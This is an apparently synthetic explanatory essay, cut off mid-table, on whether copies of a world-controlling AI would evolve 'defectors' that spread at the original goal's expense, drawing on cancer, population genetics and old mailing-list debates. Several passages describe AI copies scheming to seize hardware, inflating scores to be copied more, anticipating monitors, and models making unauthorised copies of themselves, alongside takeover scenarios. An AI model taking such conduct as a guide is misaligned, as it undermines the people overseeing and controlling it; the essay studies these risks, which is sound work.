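# Selection for defectors among the copies of a self-replicating AI, and the comparison with cancer

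## AI copies, shared goals and natural selection

A self-replicating AI is one that can start new running copies of itself. If such an AI ever came to control the world, it would probably work through a very large number of copies, and some might change in ways that made them spread faster than the rest. A similar process occurs in the body, where a cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing can outgrow its neighbours and form a tumour. Evolutionary biology is as relevant as computer science to whether this could happen among an AI's copies, and whether it would weaken the AI from within.

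### Why a world-controlling AI would run many copies

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a world republic, a world dictatorship and the case discussed here, a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans.

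A singleton is by definition able to put down internal threats, but whether a real AI could keep doing so for long is an open question. Bostrom treats it as one, writing that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies kept internal challengers from emerging.

A singleton can consist of many machines and many minds, and Bostrom allows for one that contains many independent agents with their own goals. An AI running a whole world would have work to do in many places at once, and copying itself would be an easy way to get it done. A person takes decades to train, but a copied AI, as Bostrom (2004) notes in *The Future of Human Evolution*, starts with everything the original knew, so a population of such minds could double in days or less.

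AI companies already run the same model in many data centres for millions of users, and some products divide a single job among many AI workers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about telling one AI from another, cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task.

### Three things people mean by "the copy"

The weight file is the simplest of them. Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the file can make an exact copy, and the file does not change while the model is in use.

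A running instance is a model at work on a particular task. Besides the file, it contains instructions, a record of what has happened so far, and perhaps notes from earlier jobs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model, if any, should count as a mind. They point out that an instance does not correspond to a single piece of hardware, since different servers may handle successive steps of one conversation, and one chip may work on several conversations at once. They therefore favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs through one conversation on whatever hardware, over the chip or the file, though they also take seriously two views that distinguish minds by the character the model adopts.

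Part of their argument is that two instances with identical weights can be in very different internal states, depending on what each has processed. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each word or word fragment and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st fragment draws on 64,000 separate channels of stored information. Below, a copy means one running instance with its weights, instructions and accumulated memory.

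A successor is a new AI that an existing AI builds or trains, and it need not resemble its maker much. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, contrasts this with biology, where mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI that designs its descendants makes large changes on purpose, and its lineage may never return to an earlier design.

These distinctions determine which differences pass from one generation to the next. Suppose a copy learns a bad habit while working. If the AI starts every new copy from the original weight file, with fresh instructions and an empty memory, the habit ends when the copy that learned it shuts down. If the AI duplicates the running copy, including its memory, the duplicate has the habit too. If the copy helps train a successor, the habit might pass into the successor's weights, where it would be harder to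 find. A lineage is a copy together with everything descended from it by any of these routes.

### Do identical copies share a goal?

Copies that start with the same weights and instructions have the same goal, at least in words. Whether this makes them allies depends on whether the words refer to the same thing in each copy. "Cure malaria" describes one state of the world, so a copy that brings it about achieves the goal of every other copy too. But "me" in "keep me running" refers to a different copy each time, so copies with that goal would have good reason to fight over hardware even if there were no copying errors.

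Arbel and colleagues therefore leave open whether a cluster of replicating AIs would have identical goals, competing goals, or some mixture. Evolution would not necessarily turn copies against each other. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers software that closely imitates human brains, which people could copy cheaply and whose copies would then diverge. He describes evolutionary pressures in favour of "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

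The question of selection is most interesting when the goal is like the malaria one and the copies agree at the start. The original goal is whatever the first AI was trying to achieve when it began to copy itself. The question is what could later cause its copies to pursue something else.

### How a variant spreads without trying to

One possible answer is natural selection, which does not require living things. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ in their traits, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. Any population that meets them will evolve, whether it consists of animals, cells or molecules.

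Heritable variation means differences between copies that they pass on to the copies they make. Fitness means the expected number of working descendants a variant leaves over a fixed period, not its strength or quality. The period has to be fixed because the speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, illustrates this with two types of organism that split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual has exactly two offspring, but the faster type takes over.

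His example applies to AI with very little change. An AI might have 1,000 copies, 999 of which duplicate themselves every two days. The other has a habit of breaking its work into smaller pieces and starting a helper for each, so it duplicates itself every day. New copies inherit their parent's habit.

| Day | Fast copies | Ordinary copies | Fast copies as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
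| 10 | 1,024 | 31,968 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,022,976 | 50.6% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,735,232 | 97.0% |

In this example, the fast copies become a larger share of the population because their working habit happens to produce more copies with the same habit. No copy wants to spread, and the fast ones may not even represent the fact that they are spreading. A hardware shortage would not change each type's percentage, as long as the AI shut down surplus copies without regard to type.

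Lewontin makes the same point with bacteria. If two strains divide at different speeds, selection occurs even when they have more food than they can use, so it does not require competition for scarce resources. He also describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that show selection among molecules, which have no goals. They placed bare RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a mixture that contained its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Occasional copying errors produced variants. When the researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the variant's advantage depended on what else was in the mixture.

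Removing any one of Lewontin's conditions would stop selection for the fast habit. If every copy had the same habit, there would be nothing to select. If each new copy started with the ordinary habit whatever its parent did, the fast copy would produce ordinary ones. If a central scheduler decided when to start copies and ignored requests from the copies, the fast habit would bring no advantage. But it is difficult to remove a condition for every trait that might affect copying, including traits that nobody has thought of.

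Godfrey-Smith notes that natural selection can act even on differences that arise by design, although it then explains less of the result. Offspring need not be close replicas, as long as they resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. So a line of AI successors, each redesigned by the last, could still evolve in directions that no designer chose.

### Selection inside a larger whole

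The spread of the fast copies in the table helps the original goal if smaller pieces of work are also done better. Selection becomes harmful when whatever helps a part multiply also damages the whole it belongs to.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares living things to nested Russian dolls, with genes inside chromosomes, chromosomes inside cells, cells inside bodies and, in honeybees, bodies inside colonies. Selection can act at each level. If a skin cell acquires a mutation and keeps dividing when its neighbours stop, selection among the body's cells favours the mutation, because the cell's descendants make up a growing share of them. Selection among bodies acts against it, because a person with a tumour is likely to die sooner and may leave fewer children. The outcome depends on how strong and how fast selection is at each level.

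Rainey reports an experiment in which selection at the two levels worked in opposite directions. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because green cells grew slightly faster. When they chose the yellowest wells, the mixture survived. Green cells still grew faster inside each well, but wells where they had become too common were not used to start new ones.

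In the comparison with cancer, an AI's copies correspond to cells and its original goal to the welfare of the body. A defector is a copy or lineage whose inherited traits favour its own spread at the expense of the original goal, whether or not it intends this. A copy that schemed to seize computing power for itself would be a defector, but so would one that had drifted into overstating the urgency of its tasks, if urgent tasks got more copies and the real work suffered. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, similarly observes that selfish behaviour can spread, without anyone having engineered it, among AIs that compete for use by companies and governments. He is writing about rival AIs, though, not copies of one AI that begin with a common goal.

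### The comparison with cancer

A human body grows from one fertilised egg. Its cells carry nearly the same DNA and cooperate for decades, yet some still turn into tumours. Lewontin described this as natural selection among cells, in which abnormal cells compete with normal ones and crowd them out. An AI's copies would also descend from one original and start out in agreement. If the comparison holds fully, defectors would eventually appear among them, multiply, and consume the resources that the original goal required, so a singleton AI would be self-limiting. There are reasons to doubt that it does. As Bostrom points out, a computer can check a new copy against the original before running it, while a cell has no comparable way to check its whole genome against a reference. However, bodies inherited their defences from a long line of ancestors whose defences worked well enough. A singleton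 has no rivals and would have no such ancestry, so it would have to design its defences itself, and perhaps get them right early.

The question is therefore whether defectors would arise among the copies and spread, and whether the AI could prevent this. Even if defectors would arise and spread without prevention, that would not show that such an AI is self-limiting, because an AI that foresaw the problem might be able to solve it, and Bostrom has argued that only a singleton could control evolution at all. The defeat of the original goal would not necessarily help anyone else either, since the winners would still be AIs and would hold whatever the first one had taken.

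### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI controls the world, so nobody can observe how the copies of such an AI would behave. The closest observations are recent and modest. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite tests in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They add that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their earlier paper, places AI that meets every condition for Darwinian evolution in the near future. Boudry thinks they overstate how close such AI is. Harris observes that, for now, people decide which AI systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages grow. In a singleton,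 the AI would make that decision.

The remaining evidence comes from other sources, none of which matches this case exactly. General arguments about selection apply to anything that copies itself with heritable variation, but they don't give rates. Population genetics can supply rates, given figures for how often harmful variants arise and how large their advantage is. For a singleton's copies, those figures are guesses. Bodies and insect colonies have had to deal with defectors for well over a hundred million years, though their safeguards evolved and were not planned. Researchers can watch cheats appear and spread in laboratory populations of microbes, sometimes within weeks, but microbes cannot foresee anything. Self-copying programs are more similar to AI copies because they are also software, but most are far simpler than a modern AI. Engineers have measured how often computers corrupt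 a file, but those measurements are of little use for predicting what a copy may learn once it is running. Deployed AI systems are the closest match because they have real weight files, memories and successors, although people still choose which of them to run.

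## The argument that a singleton's copies would evolve against it

The idea that an AI's copies might evolve against it predates any AI that could copy itself. People developed it on mailing lists and web forums from the late 1990s onwards, as part of a longer debate about whether natural selection would still matter once machines could redesign themselves. They had no data on real AI copies, so they mostly debated what the argument has to assume.

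### The argument in steps

1. A singleton AI would act through a very large number of copies and would go on making new ones.
2. However careful it was, some copies would come to differ from the rest.
3. Copies would pass some of these differences on to the copies they make.
4. Some inherited differences would make copies multiply faster, and some of those would do so at the expense of the original goal.
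5. Therefore defectors would make up a growing share of the copies.

The first four steps apply Lewontin's conditions to an AI and add that traits that help a copy spread can hurt the original goal. They don't establish that defectors would multiply faster than they are removed, which is necessary for them to take over, or how long a takeover would take. A share of defectors that doubled every week would matter to an AI with plans for the next few centuries, but one that doubled every million years would not.

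### Collapse, replacement or restraint

Even people who accept step 5 can draw different conclusions from it. The comparison with cancer most directly suggests collapse, in which defectors take so much hardware and energy that the singleton can no longer act as a single agency. A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place, imagined swarms of robots that build other robots. Sooner or later one robot would stop working towards the common goal without the swarm's safeguards detecting it, and its descendants would starve the rest of resources. The cause might be a corrupted blueprint, an unfamiliar input, hostile tampering, or running too long without a reset. The same contributor conceded that engineers might delay the problem long enough for most practical purposes.

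Another contributor drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the comparison with cancer. Cells that escape the body's controls are formidable, but they have not taken over life on Earth. Ordinary cells formed bodies that detect and suppress most of them, and those bodies spread over the planet.

In replacement, by contrast, the population of copies survives and may work very efficiently, but it serves only its own spread. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can lose out to another: it can lose what it holds and die out, or it can keep what it holds but become a shrinking fraction of a growing whole. Becoming a shrinking fraction might be tolerable if the original goal was to cure malaria, since malaria could stay cured while self-serving copies multiplied elsewhere, but if the goal was to make as much of something as possible, nearly everything the AI wanted would be lost.

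The remaining conclusion is that the AI foresees the danger and makes fewer copies, gives them less freedom, or decides not to expand. The law professor Peter Salib makes a similar argument about successors in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023). He argues that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original in the same way that a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans, so most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reason not to. The argument is weaker for copies, because an exact copy is presumably less dangerous to its original than a redesigned successor. It also depends on when the AI becomes able to see the risk. Salib told the Lawfare podcast that the danger of runaway self-improvement is lower if this ability emerges before the ability to self-improve. Understanding the risk later may not help, because a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep its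 new ones, as Salib wrote on the Alignment Forum.

Collapse and replacement would happen only after an AI had taken control, so they could prevent a takeover only if the AI expected them and held back. An AI that expected them might instead build better safeguards and go ahead.

People could fare badly under any of the three outcomes. A collapsing singleton might break up into warring factions after people had already lost control of the world. Copies that care only about spreading would compete with people for land and energy. A cautious AI might stop at a thousand closely supervised copies and still be strong enough to rule. Salib's argument also doesn't rule out humans building a dangerous superintelligence without help from AIs.

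### Early exchanges on the mailing lists

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, argued with Eugene Leitl about whether evolution would continue among superintelligent machines. Leitl thought a civilisation of clones would be highly unstable, because some part of a clone might by chance "grow frisky" and spread through the rest like a brush fire. Yudkowsky restated Leitl's argument more carefully. If a system tolerates any errors and has enough computing power, chance will eventually produce a "voracious subprocess". The system then needs internal defences, but errors can change those too, and the system degenerates into something like Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs compete for a computer's time and memory.

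Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of accidental attackers grows only as the logarithm of computing power, and that the defence against them does too. He did not explain why, but the reasoning is probably that an error requiring ten particular bits to be right by chance occurs about once in 1,000 tries, and one requiring 20 occurs about once in a million. A thousand times more computing power therefore makes the worst accident only about ten bits more complex.

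This is a good argument about accidents that happen in a single step. It does not cover a variant that spreads a little, changes again and spreads further, because selection can then accumulate changes that would almost never occur together by chance. Yudkowsky also set aside deliberate attack, which he did not expect, but a copy of a capable AI could plan one if its goals had changed.

The subject came up again in January 2004 on SL4, another mailing list about future technology. Perry Metzger said that getting rid of selection would be like getting rid of gravity. He argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky answered that these conditions were far from enough, and listed others. Metzger (2004) replied to each of these in turn in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

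| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan and still evolve |
| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates them |
| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough at the start, and different experiences can supply it |
| Substantial variation in reproductive success | Slight advantages add up, like compound interest |
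| Correlation between characteristics and success | Crucial for DNA, but less so once entities design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve |

Metzger anticipated much of the later debate by attributing the differences between copies to their experiences after copying. Even perfect copying would not remove these differences. The point about compound interest is also sound.

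His reply on death is weaker. Bacteria may not age as animals do, but they starve and other organisms eat them, which makes room for new ones. A growing population can undergo selection without any deaths, as Lewontin pointed out, but in a full one, existing members must die before new ones can be added. The reply on correlation fails because selection cannot spread an inherited trait that has no effect on how many descendants a copy leaves, whether the trait arose by accident or by design.

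In the breeding example, people strictly controlled which animals reproduced. The example may fit an AI better than Metzger intended. A singleton that duplicated its highest-scoring copies would be acting as a breeder, and if some copies had learned to inflate their scores, it would be selecting for that behavior.

### A singleton as the cure for evolution

Later that year Bostrom argued that uncontrolled evolution might eliminate everything people value, and that a singleton was the way to prevent it. He was concerned about future populations of people and software minds, in which tireless, joyless workers might outcompete everyone else. He considered two remedies, which were to stop unwanted variants from arising or to change the conditions so that the wanted kind reproduces at least as well as they do.

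Bostrom thought the first remedy could help but would not be enough. Verifying each copy deals with random errors, but minds also change as they grow, learn, receive upgrades and pick up ideas from one another. Joining parts of different minds can also have unexpected effects. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. Prevention also fails if even a few members of the founding population already want to multiply above all else. An AI that started from a single original could avoid this second problem, but it would still have to choose between copies that learn and copies that stay the same.

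The second remedy includes taxes, subsidies and bans on the most dangerous types. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could sustain such policies, because it has no rivals. A smaller power that held back its most productive members would lose ground to rivals that did not.

This answers the argument only if the singleton uses its freedom well. A firm whose departments grow for their own sake eventually loses customers to a more efficient firm, but a singleton has no competitors, so no outside pressure would make it act if its copies wasted half its hardware. Bostrom thought a singleton need not ban experiments because it could still step in later if one went wrong, but that assumes it would notice in time.

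Michael Wilson made a similar point on SL4 when the paper appeared, in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He wrote that the problem was competition between agents within one civilisation, and that meaningful forms of it would persist even under a "Sysop", an imagined AI overseer that stops its subjects from harming one another. In a later paper, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI names strong coordination among many parties and a strong advantage for defenders, as well as a world government, as things that could in principle stop competitive pressures. An advantage for defenders could matter inside a singleton too. If copies could easily keep their own hardware and hardly ever seize another's, a defector could multiply only into unclaimed space.

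### What it takes to evolve something complicated

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to Metzger's claim in a blog post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which opens by quoting it. The post argues that replication and competition for limited resources are not enough to produce significant evolution. How far selection shifts a trait depends on how strongly the trait covaries with reproduction, and Price's equation gives the exact relation. To produce complex adaptations, a population needs substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance over long periods, and frequent births relative to its size. These conditions must hold through many rounds of selection.

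His examples show what happens when one item is missing. Corporations compete, fail and sometimes spin off new ones, but a spin-off does not resemble its parent very closely. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, at most four generations of selection can accumulate. Stars that burn out early disappear and leave the longer-lived ones, but the survivors do not pass their longevity on to new stars, so the effects of selection do not build up.

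The example most similar to AI copies is the nanodevice, a molecule-sized machine that builds more of itself. Such machines could copy their instructions almost perfectly, particularly if the designers encrypted the instructions, so selection would have very little variation to act on. Yudkowsky allows for "prions", his term for faults in a device's body that it passes to its offspring even though its instructions are correct, but he doubts that they would matter. The prion he imagines saves one carbon atom and cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million.

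The AI equivalent of a prion would be something a copy passes on outside its weights, such as its notes or accumulated memory. This comparison works against Yudkowsky's position, because a note can have a large effect. If a copy wrote in its notes that its successors should start a helper for every small task, the rate of copying might double.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that there would be too few generations. Nanodevices would fill the available space after a modest number of doublings and then stop multiplying. He estimates that once they had consumed the Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died, because diamond machinery hardly wears out. Growth by AI copies would also take few doublings, since a single copy needs only 40 to become a trillion. But the copies may not last as long as nanodevices. Running copies of today's models often last only as long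 as a task, and an AI that worked this way would keep replacing them indefinitely. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, which would take a little over two years at one generation a day.

### One broken brake

A reader commenting on the same post accepts that the conditions may be necessary for evolving complex structures, but points out that a variant need not be complex to be disastrous. In the reader's example, tiny robots replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. One robot mutates, and its offspring, which lack a working shut-off circuit, multiply without limit. The reader calls this one-step selection and adds that it could also decide which kind of space colonist dominates the frontier, a case the economist Robin Hanson had raised.

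This is the most important objection to Yudkowsky's list, because even if an AI's copies could never evolve the equivalent of new organs, they might still endanger it. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) supports the distinction, reporting a growing consensus that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited type of evolution, but not for an open-ended type that keeps producing new kinds of organism.

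A designer can limit one-step selection by fitting several brakes. If one copy in a million loses any given brake, and the failures are independent, then one in a trillion loses two and one in a million trillion loses three. Losing one brake brings no advantage while the others still work, so selection does not multiply the copies that have lost only some of them. But the failures might well not be independent. The copies would have the same weights and hence the same blind spots, and an argument that persuaded a copy to ignore one brake might persuade it to ignore them all.

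A robot that has only lost its brake is also easy to spot, and it would need further changes, built up through cumulative selection, to avoid detection. A copy of a capable AI, by contrast, can already plan, write software and anticipate what a monitor will look for. If a single change altered its goal, it could immediately use those abilities to pursue the new one. Selection would not have to produce these complex abilities, because the first AI's training had already done so.

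### Is error correction cheap enough?

In another exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that superintelligences would not undergo Darwinian evolution because error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to repair damage, require very few extra resources. If using 0.001% more resources could prevent every future mutation, an AI would do so rather than lose more than that to mutations. The participant added that nearly any goal would give an AI a reason to prevent mutations, and that random errors were unlikely to improve hardware that a superintelligence had already optimised.

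The other participant accepted that such codes prevent accidental changes but doubted that they keep an AI's goals stable while its reasoning abilities change. The first replied that this was a separate problem, the AI's own version of aligning a successor, and that it would arise in at most a few rounds of self-improvement, before the AI spread widely.

The 0.001% was an illustration, but the reasoning holds for stored files. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, another forum post, shows how far some people have come to accept this reasoning. It proposed that replicators should never copy their own instructions and should download them from a higher-level machine each time. Its author later added that error correction and checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, were probably enough.

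The reply about successors assumes that an AI finishes learning before it spreads. This is possible, but an AI that ran a world for a long time would meet situations it had not prepared for, and its copies would need to learn from them. An error-correcting code can restore a copy's files to an earlier state, but the AI would need another way to judge whether what the copy had learned since then was an improvement.

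### Correcting the corrector

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, a long LessWrong post written partly in answer to Yudkowsky, centres its case on the claim that a singleton could not escape selection by being a single thing. Its hardware wears out and needs replacing, the parts store different information, and some of that information will be better than the rest at keeping itself in existence. Every singleton therefore contains a population. The post argues that denying that this population would evolve requires assuming that not one of quadrillions of variants ever had any advantage.

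The post also criticises Yudkowsky for treating evolution as small random mutations that pass from parent to offspring. An AI's internal learning constantly produces new code, and the AI can transfer whole blocks of it between machines without waiting for a new generation. A variant also has no fixed advantage, such as 3%, because the same code may help in one setting and harm in another. These are fair criticisms of a simple model, and they suggest that selection among AI copies could be fast.

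The argument does not show that selection for defectors would be strong. An advantage can be greater than zero and still be too small to matter, which was Yudkowsky's original complaint about Metzger. The post estimates that such a system would cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most, but its author says they are unable to calculate the rate. The post instead extends the historical growth of energy use until waste heat makes the Earth's surface uninhabitable, which does not measure how quickly variants spread. One reader answered that selection inside a superintelligence might be so weak, and its error correction so good, that the effect would not be measurable before the Sun exploded.

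The post's other main objection is a regress. If a controller keeps the copies from defecting, something has to correct errors in the controller, and something else has to correct errors in the corrector. For random faults, redundancy is enough. Suppose three controllers vote and each independently goes wrong once in a million decisions. The majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion, and no fourth controller has to supervise them, because each checks the other two. Another reader similarly suggested that redundancy could keep one central controller unchanged while it directed simpler systems that were free to adapt.

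Voting does not help against a mistake that all three controllers make for the same reason, and here the post is more convincing. A flipped bit can be identified by comparison with a reference file, but there may be no reference for a change that came about through learning, and a network's weights can contain behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Three identical controllers with the same wrong definition of a defector would agree every time. The regress is therefore a serious problem for judging goals, but a minor one for copying accurately.

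### Which premises need evidence

The premise that there would be many copies is the easiest to accept, but their number matters less than how they descend from one another. If an AI makes a billion copies directly from a master copy, a protected reference version, each is one step from the original. If it reaches a billion by repeated doubling, each is about 30 steps away, and a change at any step can pass to every later copy in that line. Cumulative selection requires these long chains of descent, which an AI could avoid by making all its working copies from the master.

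The premise that copies will inevitably differ combines two claims, one about copying errors and one about learning, that need separate evidence. Engineers can measure how often computers alter a file without anyone noticing, which will show whether copying errors matter at all. Copies will certainly learn different things, but how often this affects what a copy is trying to achieve can't be settled by argument, and the best evidence available is observations of AI systems with long memories.

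The AI could largely decide what its copies inherit. It could start every new copy from the same master copy, but it would then lose whatever the old copies had learned. Alternatively, it could collect the useful lessons and add them to the master copy. That would remove selection among lineages, but a harmful lesson that got into the master copy would reach every later copy without having to outcompete anything. Studies of what AI models pick up from one another's notes and outputs are relevant to how well an AI could filter the lessons.

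Whether some copies can multiply at the goal's expense depends on who decides which copies are made. Copies that can start other copies have the most direct way to do this. A central allocator would prevent that, but it has to judge copies by some measure, and a copy that looks more useful than it is would then be copied more. Experiments with microbes and self-copying programs can show how readily such cheats appear when reproduction depends on a measure of success.

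Finally, the argument depends on an unstated assumption that nothing removes defectors as fast as they multiply. Bodies and insect colonies are the main evidence against that assumption. Whether an AI could do as well depends on what safeguards it could build, how often defectors arise, how much faster they copy themselves, and how long the AI takes to find them.

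## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread, can show which quantities most affect how soon defectors would take over. In an invented example, an AI keeps its population at a million copies and replaces every copy once a day, so a generation lasts one day. It makes each new copy from a running copy, not from a master copy. One copying in a billion introduces an error that makes the new copy a defector, and the defector's own copies inherit the error.

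### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is one parent's value for the trait, z̄ is the average over all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the average value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. E is the average over all parents. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if neither.

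The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of transmission, which covers any systematic difference between parents and offspring, including copying errors.

For the AI, let z be 1 for a defector and 0 for any other copy, so that z̄ is the share of defectors. Suppose one of the million copies is a defector, and defectors leave 1% more copies than the rest. Even with so few defectors, selection raises their share by about ten billionths a day, while new copying errors raise it by one billionth. Without selection, errors would turn only about 0.04% of the copies into defectors in a thousand years.

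The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything without fitness figures. Critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation is useful here because Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. If the variance or the slope is zero, there is no selection, as Lewontin's conditions also imply.

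### How long a takeover would take

The AI makes a million copies a day, and one in a billion is a new defector, so a defector arises about every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. Most defectors with a small advantage soon disappear by chance. A defector with a 1% advantage leaves 1.01 copies on average. If the number of copies follows the Poisson distribution, the standard assumption for counts of independent random events, the defector has a 36% chance of leaving none.

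*Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) reviews the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's solution to this problem. A new variant with a small advantage s escapes early loss with a probability of about 2s, which is 2% here. On average, it takes 50 new defectors to produce one lasting lineage, so a lasting lineage appears about every 137 years. The ratio of defectors to other copies then grows by 1% a day, so defectors take about 1,390 days to go from one in a million to half the population. The real figure would probably be nearer 1,000 days, because a lineage that survives has usually, by chance, grown faster than average at the start.

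Haldane's approximation works only for small advantages. The general method uses the fact that a lineage dies out only if the lineages of all the founder's copies die out. If x is the probability that a lineage dies out, then x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + …, where p₀ is the probability that the founder leaves no copies, p₁ that it leaves one, and so on. For a defector that leaves two copies on average while the others leave one, x is about 0.2.

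| Defector's advantage per day | Chance that a new lineage survives | Average wait for a surviving lineage | Days from one copy to half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 137 years | 1,390 |
| 10% | 18% | 16 years | 145 |
| 100% | 80% | 3.4 years | 20 |

In every row, the wait is much longer than the spread. This helps a small singleton, but the wait is inversely proportional to the number of copies. An AI with a billion copies would produce a defector every day and a lasting lineage with a 1% advantage every 50 days. With a trillion copies, about 20 such lineages would start each day. The spread would take only slightly longer in a larger population, because it depends on the logarithm of the population's size. With a billion copies, it would take about 2,080 days.

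The example also supports Yudkowsky's view that complex adaptations would take a long time to evolve. If each of ten successive changes were as rare as the first and gave another 1% advantage, they would take about 1,400 years in the population of a million. A single change that doubled the rate of copying would take less than four years, including the wait.

The 2% figure depends on how much the number of offspring varies by chance. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove a more general formula, in which the chance of survival is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. The variance is about 1 under the Poisson assumption. A scheduler that replaced nearly every copy with exactly one new copy might reduce it to 0.1. New defectors would then be less likely to die out by chance, and one with a 1% advantage would have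 nearly a 20% chance of surviving.

The calculation also assumes that members of a new lineage reproduce independently. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that this is reasonable in biology while a variant is very rare, because its carriers can then be studied separately from the rest of the population. The assumption would be less reasonable for AI copies that recognised one another and cooperated.

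### Removing defectors faster than they multiply

So far nothing in the example removes defectors. Suppose the AI inspects its copies and shuts down the defectors it finds, so that each defector leaves b successors on average. If b is below 1, every lineage of defectors eventually dies out, but F new defectors arise each generation. Any generation then contains F new defectors, bF descended from those that arose one generation earlier, b²F from those that arose two generations earlier, and so on, for a total of F/(1 − b).

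In the example, F is 0.001, so if b is 0.9 the average number of defectors is 0.01, and on most days there are none. The average rises steeply as b approaches 1, and if b is above 1 it keeps growing until defectors fill the available hardware.

The inspection needed to keep b below 1 depends on how fast defectors multiply, so a rate that contains slow defectors indefinitely can fail completely against fast ones. If defectors have a 1% advantage, removing 1% of them a day is enough. If they double every day, the AI has to remove more than half of them daily. If it inspected its copies only once a week, a single doubling defector could have 128 descendants by the next inspection.

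The number of defectors also grows with the population that produces them. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, points out that unauthorised copies can increase without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor, as long as the authorised population keeps expanding. With a trillion copies and b still at 0.9, the AI would have about 10,000 defectors at any time. They would still be only one in 100 million, so if they only wasted their own hardware, they would hardly hinder the original goal. If a single defector could corrupt a master copy or start a war, the number of defectors would matter more than their share of the population.

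The formula treats all defectors as equally easy to catch. If a few have an inherited trait that helps them pass inspection, their b may be above 1 even though the average is well below 1. Inspection would then remove their competitors and leave these few to multiply.

### Why a singleton's safeguards have to be designed

A cell that multiplies at the body's expense faces selection at two levels, and the Price equation can separate them. Let j stand for a group and k for a member of that group. The selection term then becomes:

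Cov(w, z) = Covⱼ(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + Eⱼ[Covₖ(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)]

Here wⱼₖ and zⱼₖ are the relative fitness and trait value of member k of group j, and Wⱼ and Zⱼ are their averages over the group. Covⱼ is a covariance across groups, Covₖ is a covariance across members within a group, and Eⱼ is an average over groups. The first term is selection between groups and the second is selection within groups.

To illustrate the two terms, suppose two rival AIs, A and B, each have 500,000 of the million copies. A has no defectors. Half of B's copies are defectors, and they damage B's work so badly that B falls behind A.

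| | Copies today | Defectors today | Copies tomorrow | Defectors tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 500,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 0 |
| AI B | 500,000 | 250,000 (50%) | 400,000 | 225,000 (56%) |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 250,000 (25%) | 1,000,000 | 225,000 (22.5%) |

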